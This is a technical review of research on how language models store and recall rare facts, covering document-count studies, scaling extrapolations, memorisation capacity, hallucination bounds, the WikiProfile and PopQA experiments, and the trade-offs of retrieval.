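On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. Model size also mattered. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern, and so did both model families on Natural Questions.

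Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took questions from Natural Questions that five people had annotated, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. Questions about rare facts tend to ask for simple facts, and the Wikipedia pages about obscure subjects are short. But the annotators had the page in front of them, so this shows only that these questions are easy to answer with the text. They could still be hard to answer from memory.

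Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence from a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model had already got most of them wrong.

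This is good evidence that training on relevant documents improves accuracy, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably caused some of its drop in accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by scoring only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but less training would lower accuracy on those questions too.

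Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, repeated the comparison with a stricter count. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus, 97 million educational web pages, is public. For each question, they retrieved 100 pages with BM25, kept those that contained the answer string, and had a language model check whether the text around the string answered the question. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such pages as on questions with one to five. On the Natural Questions items for which they found no such page, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only 0.8% right.

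### How large a model would rare facts need?

Kandpal and colleagues then asked whether larger models would solve the problem. They took the questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98). They extended the line until it reached the accuracy of people or of a strong Fusion-in-Decoder retrieval system.

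The paper gives two different estimates of how large a model would need to be to be competitive on rare facts. The introduction puts it at around one quadrillion parameters (10<sup>15</sup>), while the section on larger models puts it at over one quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) for BLOOM, a thousand times more. The lower figure may come from the paper's other fitted lines, for BLOOM on TriviaQA and GPT-Neo on both datasets, which gave varying sizes.

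Neither number deserves much trust. The required size is

$$N=N_0\cdot 10^{\,g/s}$$

where N<sub>0</sub> is the size of the largest existing model, g is the number of points still missing and s is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in size. Because the slope is in the exponent, small errors in it become enormous. Suppose a model of BLOOM's size were 30 points short. A slope of 8 points gives 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, and a slope of 4.4 points gives 10<sup>18</sup>. BLOOM comes in only a handful of sizes, with none between 7 and 176 billion, so a single model largely fixes the slope. The high R² shows that the line fits across the 2.5 powers of ten that the models cover, but the quintillion figure extends it by almost seven more.

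The larger problem is that accuracy probably doesn't rise in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions sorted into seven groups by obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 points over the whole test, but 7 points in the easiest group, 30 in the fourth, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the most obscure. Li describes each group with an S-curve, which is nearly flat while models are too small to answer the questions, steep in the middle, and flat again once they can answer nearly all of them. A line fitted to the flat beginning of the curve will predict that enormous models are needed.

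In the sixth group, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model at 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 16.5% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67.4%. At 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match GPT-5.5, which would take up about two million terabytes. With extended reasoning switched on, the two models scored 46.4% and 69.5%, and the same rate gives about 10<sup>15</sup> parameters. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's size, but Li estimates it at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. The sixth group is a somewhat unfair test of the straight line, because Li put a question in it only if a particular open model with a trillion parameters had missed it, which lowers the open models' scores.

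Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-curve directly. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references existed and suited the topic. For the 16 models in their main fit, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters,

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

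P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times more literature on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion.

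Fifty trillion is 20 times smaller than a quadrillion and 20,000 times smaller than a quintillion. The comparison is loose, because a model that chooses its own references can pick those it recalls best, while answering a question requires one particular fact. The formula also explains only 60% of the variation. Still, the 2022 line probably overestimated the required size by a lot.

But Kandpal and colleagues were right about the direction. The best models in Li's test got only 22% to 28% of the most obscure questions right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Better training methods haven't made up for smaller size either. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

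According to Kandpal and colleagues, collecting more text would not help much either, since a corpus five times larger usually brings only small gains. A more varied corpus might not help either. The Pile and ROOTS, the training corpora for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, have separate origins, but their document counts for TriviaQA questions have a rank correlation of 0.96, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the other.

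### Giving the model the text

Kandpal and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo with oracle retrieval, giving it the 300 words around the correct answer from the gold Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts. The trend also reversed, and the models did best on questions with few relevant documents, as people had.

They then replaced the gold text with the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. BM25 found the answer somewhat less often for rare facts than for common ones, so retrieval does not fully solve the problem. But GPT-Neo with BM25 beat closed-book GPT-Neo at every level of document count, and the gains were again largest for rare facts. In Ren and colleagues' later test, GPT-4 gained nothing from BM25 on Natural Questions, but GPT-Neo is much weaker and had more to gain.

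Gu and colleagues measured how much a supplied passage helps when the answer is known to be in the training data. They gave each nanochat model about 200 words from a page in its pretraining corpus that answered the question. The scores are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions, and the ranges cover different versions of each model.

| Model | Parameters | Closed-book | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
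| nanochat d20 | 561 million | 0.3–0.4 | 2.1–2.8 |
| nanochat d32 | 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8 | 46.8–51.6 |
| nanochat d34 | 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0 | 47.9–50.3 |

The two larger models had already trained on these pages, but in most cases their accuracy at least doubled when they were given one to read. Only the smallest model's accuracy did not rise with the number of pages, and Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to memorise. But it could hardly answer even when given the passage, so we can infer little about its memory from its closed-book score.

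Unlike the models in Kandpal and colleagues' oracle test, the larger nanochat models still did better on common facts with the passage than without it. It isn't clear why, but it could be because the nanochat models are smaller than most of the GPT-Neo family or because the two teams counted documents differently.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches a model's pretraining data for a document related to the question, checks that it is relevant, and passes it to the model. The system considerably reduced the model's weakness on rarely documented facts and worked better than retrieving from an outside source. So the text a model needs may already be in its training data, even when the model can't answer from memory.

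### How much a model can store

One possible explanation is that a model lacks the capacity to store rare facts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no grammar or patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and therefore contained 64 × log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 704 bits of information. They calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the sequences using the trained model's predictions, and subtracted this from the sequences' total information to get the amount the model had memorised.

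As the number of sequences grew, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at a limit proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Their example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6\approx2.9\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}\approx3.6\ \text{gigabytes}$$

This is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text, or about one yes-or-no answer per page. A birthday takes log<sub>2</sub> 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, which is the model's capacity for about 4,400 tokens of training text, not counting whatever the model needs to connect the date with the person. Morris and colleagues put the training text at about 7 terabytes, roughly 1,900 times the model's capacity. At the usual four or so characters per token, it would be nearer 60 terabytes, so the true ratio may be higher.

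Other papers report less than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from the same kind of test on a different family of models, and *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits for invented facts. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity would be only 0.8 gigabytes. A model also needs some of its capacity for language, code and reasoning.

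But lack of space can't be the whole explanation. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. BLOOM is 25 times larger and still misses facts that are in Wikipedia. However, the estimate relies on a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, measured in models that saw each fact 1,000 times, while pretraining usually goes through the corpus only once.

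Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition models need to memorise facts. They trained models of up to 500 million parameters on a table of company records, such as founding dates and legal representatives. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models could hardly memorise the facts accurately, and their capacity kept growing until about 1,000 passes. Facts learned later also tended to overwrite earlier ones. Lu and colleagues estimate that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. This estimate, too, is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained.

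When a model trains on a corpus in a single pass, a fact is repeated only if different documents state it. Training can update the weights on a fact 10,000 times if it appears in 10,000 documents, but only ten times if it appears in ten, with much other text in between. This probably explains much of BLOOM's curve. It also explains why larger models do better on rare facts, if their extra capacity makes weakly learned facts less likely to be overwritten.

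Models can retain information after a single exposure. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 models correctly answered 54% to 68% of multiple-choice questions about entities that appeared once in their training corpus, where guessing would give 25%. Choosing from four options is much easier than producing the answer, so models may store some rare facts but have difficulty recalling them.

### Facts seen once and wrong answers

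When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes up an answer instead of declining to give one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. The proof covers arbitrary facts, like birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer occurs exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

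If the training data contains ten birthday statements, eight about people who come up at least twice and two about people who come up once, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. By an argument that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate also estimates the probability that the next birthday question concerns someone who never came up. Even an ideal learner that memorised all ten statements would have no information about the missing people, and any date it guessed for one of them would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

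The theorem puts this precisely. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err}\ge\text{sr}-\Big(\delta+\varepsilon_N+\frac{2}{W}\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_N=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here err is the rate of wrong answers and sr is the singleton rate. W is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. N is the number of training examples, and ε<sub>N</sub> is an allowance for chance that shrinks as N grows. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the model gives its answers and how often such answers occur in the training distribution.

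If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18% with 100 million. This lower bound approaches 20% as the data grow. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes simulations in which wrong answers rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts.

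This doesn't fully explain BLOOM's curve. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once. Yet BLOOM got about three-quarters of questions wrong when there were around ten relevant documents, of which three or four probably gave the answer. The theorem sets a minimum error rate that holds even for a learner with perfect memory, but real models also forget, or never properly learn, much of what they have seen.

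The limit applies only to calibrated models. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated, because its output would look nothing like its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a miscalibrated model could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses.

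Whether a model guesses or says "I don't know" matters most for facts like dates, where any guess looks plausible. In Li's test, 37% to 47% of questions about years got wrong answers, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Exact-match scoring on TriviaQA gives zero to both "I don't know" and an invented date, so BLOOM's scores don't show how many of its misses on rare facts were made-up answers.

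## Facts that models store but cannot recall: the WikiProfile test

When a model answers a closed-book question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Comparing accuracy with document counts, as in the previous section, can't separate the two. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile that can. The paper calls missing facts empty shelves and stored facts that the model can't reach lost keys. The difference matters for retrieval because better training or longer thinking might help a model recall a stored fact without any search, but neither can supply a fact it never stored.

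### Encoded facts and known facts

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts and wrote ten questions about each. It also used Google Search to discard questions with more than one possible answer.

One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored, or encoded, this fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. In the other, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The text doesn't mention Paterson, but it gives the band's name, its city, the year it formed and the other three founders. Across all the facts, the median length of the preceding text is 100 words.

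Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the article's text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions, also in two wordings, ask which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The question's grade is the share of correct answers, leaving out vague answers and refusals:

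$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

Here c<sub>q</sub> is the number of correct answers and i<sub>q</sub> the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact f if it passes at least one of the two questions with the article's text, and knows the fact if it passes all four without it:

$$\text{encoded: }\exists\,q\in\mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad \text{known: }\forall\,q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

Suppose a model names Paterson in three of eight continuations and in six of eight answers to the question that follows the text. The second grade is 0.75, which is high enough to show that the model encodes the fact. Without the text, the model then gets seven of eight answers right on three of the four questions, but only four of eight on the last. That last grade is exactly 0.5, which is too low, so the model doesn't know the fact.

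Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a stricter test for knowing a fact than for encoding it. They reason that reproducing a fact in any context shows the model has stored it, while real knowledge should survive rewording. But a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions, and as known only if it passes all four others, which creates a gap even when all six questions are equally hard. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.9 would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. Real results aren't independent, so the distortion is smaller, but part of the measured gap comes from the definitions.

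### What the models recalled

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models that Google and OpenAI released in 2025. Each model answered with and without thinking, which is text that a model writes for itself before answering. They always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts. The table shows results for six of the models as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

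| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them. For GPT-5, the figure was 34%. GPT-5 had encoded about 95% of the facts, so by these definitions most of its errors were failures to recall facts it had encoded.

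The 34% failure rate includes every fact for which GPT-5 missed any of the four questions. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Combined with the total, this implies that it failed in both directions on only about 8% of encoded facts. An ordinary closed-book test usually asks about a fact once, in one direction, so it would find fewer recall failures than WikiProfile does.

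Calderon and colleagues also conclude that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily recall them better. They cite Google's Gemma 3 family, in which the share of facts that are encoded but unknown rises from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the 1-billion-parameter model had encoded few. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it knew without thinking rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion, so recall also improved a great deal with size.

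### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Across the leading models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them, whereas researchers had usually attributed failures on rare facts to a lack of capacity.

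The small gap in encoding is partly a ceiling effect, since scores cannot exceed 100%. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, so a rare fact was eleven times as likely to be missing. Rarity still affects storage, but the leading models fail to encode so few of these facts that recall accounts for far more of their errors.

### Reversed questions

The failures on reverse questions resemble an effect that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a virtual reality film called *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions but the correct description for only 0.1%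 of names. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% from name to description and 0.0% in reverse. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not learned even a weak link from description to name.

Berglund and colleagues also found the effect in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name from one of these pairs, GPT-4 named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because they couldn't check the order in which the names appeared in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private people. But Meta's Llama models, which had no such later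 training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Their tentative explanation is that training only rewards a model for predicting the next words. An update on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but does not require the model to predict A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. For the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks.

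Calderon and colleagues argue that models do store the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. Their evidence is that, in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for 9 of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four.

But a model that has only learned to go from a band to its bassist can still answer the reverse question when it is multiple choice. The options for the question about Paterson include Love and Money, so the model can consider each band in turn and pick the one that leads to Paterson. Because one-way storage would produce the same result, the multiple-choice scores don't settle which account is right.

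Putting the fact in the prompt removes the problem almost completely. When Berglund and colleagues included the statement in one order and asked for it in the other, every size of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100%, including one with 350 million parameters. A model can therefore use a retrieved passage to answer a reverse question even if the passage states the fact in the forward order.

### How thinking helps

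With thinking switched on, the models trained to use it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so the benefit may depend on training.

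It's a little surprising that thinking helps, since these questions need no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues believe it helps a model recall stored facts, because thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts a model had not encoded. But those facts may also be harder to infer, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related ones too. Calderon and colleagues accept that their data don't rule out inference.

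Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested more directly what thinking adds, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. First, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With ordinary thinking, the model scored about 28% and 57%. So on a single try, most of the gain from thinking seems to come from the extra computation, whatever the words are.

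The content of the model's thinking mattered more when the model had many tries and only needed to be right once. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. These facts generally helped considerably more than filler text. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it answered correctly when given its own list of the other kings. Meaningless text of the same length did not help.

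The facts a model writes in its thinking can also be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was right, and 32.2% were right when at least one was wrong. Some of this gap arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

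### Do the weights lack the facts?

WikiProfile shows that a wrong closed-book answer is poor evidence that a model never stored the fact. The 95% to 98% figure may not apply beyond this test, however. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to give it priority in training, and they warn that other sources may give different results. Even the least-viewed fifth of the facts are about subjects with a Wikipedia article. The weights can't contain facts from private documents or events after training, so thinking can't recover them. BLOOM, the main model in Kandpal and colleagues' study, was also much weaker than GPT-5 and may have stored far fewer facts.

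The encoding test may overstate what models store, because a strong model might infer the answer from 100 words of context without having stored it. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so the context doesn't simply reveal the answer, but a larger model knows more related facts and can make better guesses. Running the test on articles written after a model's training would show how often the model guesses correctly.

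Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a much smaller cue in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. If a model failed 21 times, they told it the word's first letter. The letter raised the success rate on English words by 50 points compared with another try without it, and a wrong letter lowered the rate. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" 21 times when the word was "unilateralism", then got it right in 20 of 20 attempts after learning it began with u. They could not tell whether the letter helped the models retrieve a stored word or only narrowed their search among words that fit the definition.

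These results suggest that retrieved text might help by cueing recall as well as by supplying the answer. WikiProfile's context is about as long as the 100-word passages that Karpukhin and colleagues indexed, and it stops just before the answer. With this context, GPT-5 met the test for having encoded 95% of the facts, but it passed both direct questions for only about 79% without the context. The cueing effect is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues did not use a retriever and the two percentages come from different passing rules.

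In Ren and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GPT-4 did worse with closely related passages that lacked the answer than it did from memory. Such passages may offer plausible wrong answers, while WikiProfile's context comes from the right article and leads up to the right answer. If cueing helps a real system, it would raise m, the accuracy when retrieval misses the evidence, but probably only when the retriever finds the right article and misses the right sentence.

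### Training models to recall better

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tried to improve recall with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They had gpt-oss-20b think about TriviaQA questions and answer from memory. An exact match earned 1 point, and an answer that contained the correct one among other words earned half a point. The content of the thinking did not affect the reward.

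Exact match on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of this gain came from the model learning to give short answers. Ma and Hewitt also used a fairer score, in which another model extracted the answer before a program checked it. On that score, the model improved from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, its gain from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning of this kind can help a model recall facts it has stored, but it teaches the model almost no new ones, and a 20-billion-parameter model has probably not stored most of the facts in SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt did not compare the trained model with one that reads a passage.

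Active Reading, by contrast, tries to store more facts in a model's weights in a form it can recall. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study a document, such as making a timeline, linking it to related ideas or writing quiz questions. The model then applied each method to the document, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting text.

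Their main test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 either on the Wikipedia articles for those questions or on about 4 billion words generated from those articles. They ran a similar test with FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

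| Method | SimpleQA questions with Wikipedia sources | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Trained on the documents themselves | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Trained with Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B reading the gold documents | 65.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct reading the gold documents | 90.6 | 57.4 |

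Repeating the articles word for word helped little, while varied text about the same facts raised the score about ninefold. On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model matched the same model reading the gold documents. But that reader, an 8-billion-parameter model, was weak because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The larger reader scored 24 points higher than Active Reading, though part of its lead comes from its size. On FinanceBench, where some questions need calculation as well as recall, even the small reader was 19 points ahead.

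The training documents were also unusually easy because they covered only the articles behind the test questions, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, the score fell substantially. They recovered the score by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and by mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text.

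Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. They generated one trillion tokens of text, about 170,000 per article, and trained on it four times. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA set, up from 7.3%, and nearly matched the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 at 24.9%. It improved by only two points on Natural Questions and four on TriviaQA. They did not run a real retrieval system, but they note that good ones perform close to the gold-document scores on these tests. They conclude that a substantial gap remains between retrieval and answering from memory.

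## Rare and popular entities: the PopQA experiments

Models recall facts about obscure subjects much less reliably than facts about famous ones, and retrieval helps most with the obscure ones. If a model can already answer a question, though, a search adds expense and delay and can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so always retrieving isn't necessarily best. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured the gains and losses from retrieval on the same questions, then tested a rule for choosing between memory and retrieval.

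### Questions sorted by page views

Mallen and colleagues built their test set, PopQA, from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relationship and an object, such as the film *Black*, "director" and Sanjay Leela Bhansali. They chose 16 relationship types and wrote one question template for each, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", which produced about 14,000 questions. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Unlike Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, page views require no access to the training data, and a system can look them up before it answers.

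PopQA's sampling favors famous subjects because obscure ones would otherwise have filled nearly the whole set. Its average scores depend on this mix and don't estimate how often a model can answer the questions people really ask.

The PopQA experiments tested ten models: four from the GPT-Neo family, four from Meta's OPT family, and OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-002 and davinci-003. Prompts for the open models included 15 solved examples before each question, while prompts for the GPT-3 models included none, to save money. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the listed answers, so davinci-003 was not penalized for replying in full sentences.

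GPT-3 correctly answered about 35% of the questions from memory, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 15%, the 20-billion one 16% and davinci-003 19%. Some of these correct answers are probably luck. A model can often guess a person's nationality from the name, and "red" is a decent guess for any question about colour.

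Mallen and colleagues then added the top Wikipedia paragraph from either BM25 or Contriever, a dense retriever, to the prompt. With Contriever's paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat closed-book davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. If davinci-003 is the size of the original GPT-3, it has about 65 times as many parameters as that GPT-Neo model.

### Does a larger model learn rare facts?

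Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models improve mainly on popular subjects. Accuracy rose clearly with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views and stayed almost flat for obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues had found that larger models did better on rare facts too, though the gains were slow.

Mallen and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests used datasets dominated by popular subjects, so even their rare questions were not very obscure. Li's S-curves support this. Going from 6 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion is an increase of about 1.5 powers of ten, so the rise from 15% to 19% is fewer than three points per tenfold increase, close to the two points Li found for the most obscure facts. PopQA's questions about the least popular subjects seem to lie on the flat beginning of the curve, and the rare questions in Natural Questions a little further along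 it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because davinci-003 also differs from GPT-Neo in its training and prompt. But the papers agree that larger models can reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and that no practical model size is enough for the rarest ones.

### Four outcomes for each question

Overall, adding the paragraph Contriever retrieved raised davinci-003's accuracy by seven points. To examine this gain, Mallen and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the model answered correctly without the paragraph and with it. For each group, they also computed recall@1, the share of questions for which the single retrieved paragraph contained a listed answer.

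| davinci-003 from memory | davinci-003 with the paragraph | Share of questions | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 0.83 |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 0.14 |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 0.88 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 0.11 |

The model answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without retrieval, 10% only without it, and 17% only with it. Accuracy was therefore 34% closed-book and 41% with retrieval. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would score 51%. With retrieval, the model got wrong almost three in ten of the questions it had answered correctly from memory.

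The recall figures explain most of this. When the paragraph rescued an answer, it nearly always contained the right one, and when it spoiled an answer, it rarely did. Multiplying each group's share by its recall gives the overall recall:

$$R=0.24\times0.83+0.10\times0.14+0.17\times0.88+0.49\times0.11\approx0.42$$

The same arithmetic gives the model's accuracy when the paragraph contained the answer and when it didn't. When it did, the accuracy was (0.24 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.88) / 0.42, or about 84%.

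| | Share of questions | From memory | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Paragraph lacks the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 33 points on the 42% of questions where the retriever found a useful paragraph, and cut it by about half on the other 58%. The gain outweighed the loss, so retrieval improved accuracy overall. Without retrieval, the model was also more accurate on the questions where the retriever succeeded (51%) than on those where it failed (22%), so the retriever and the model tended to fail on the same questions.

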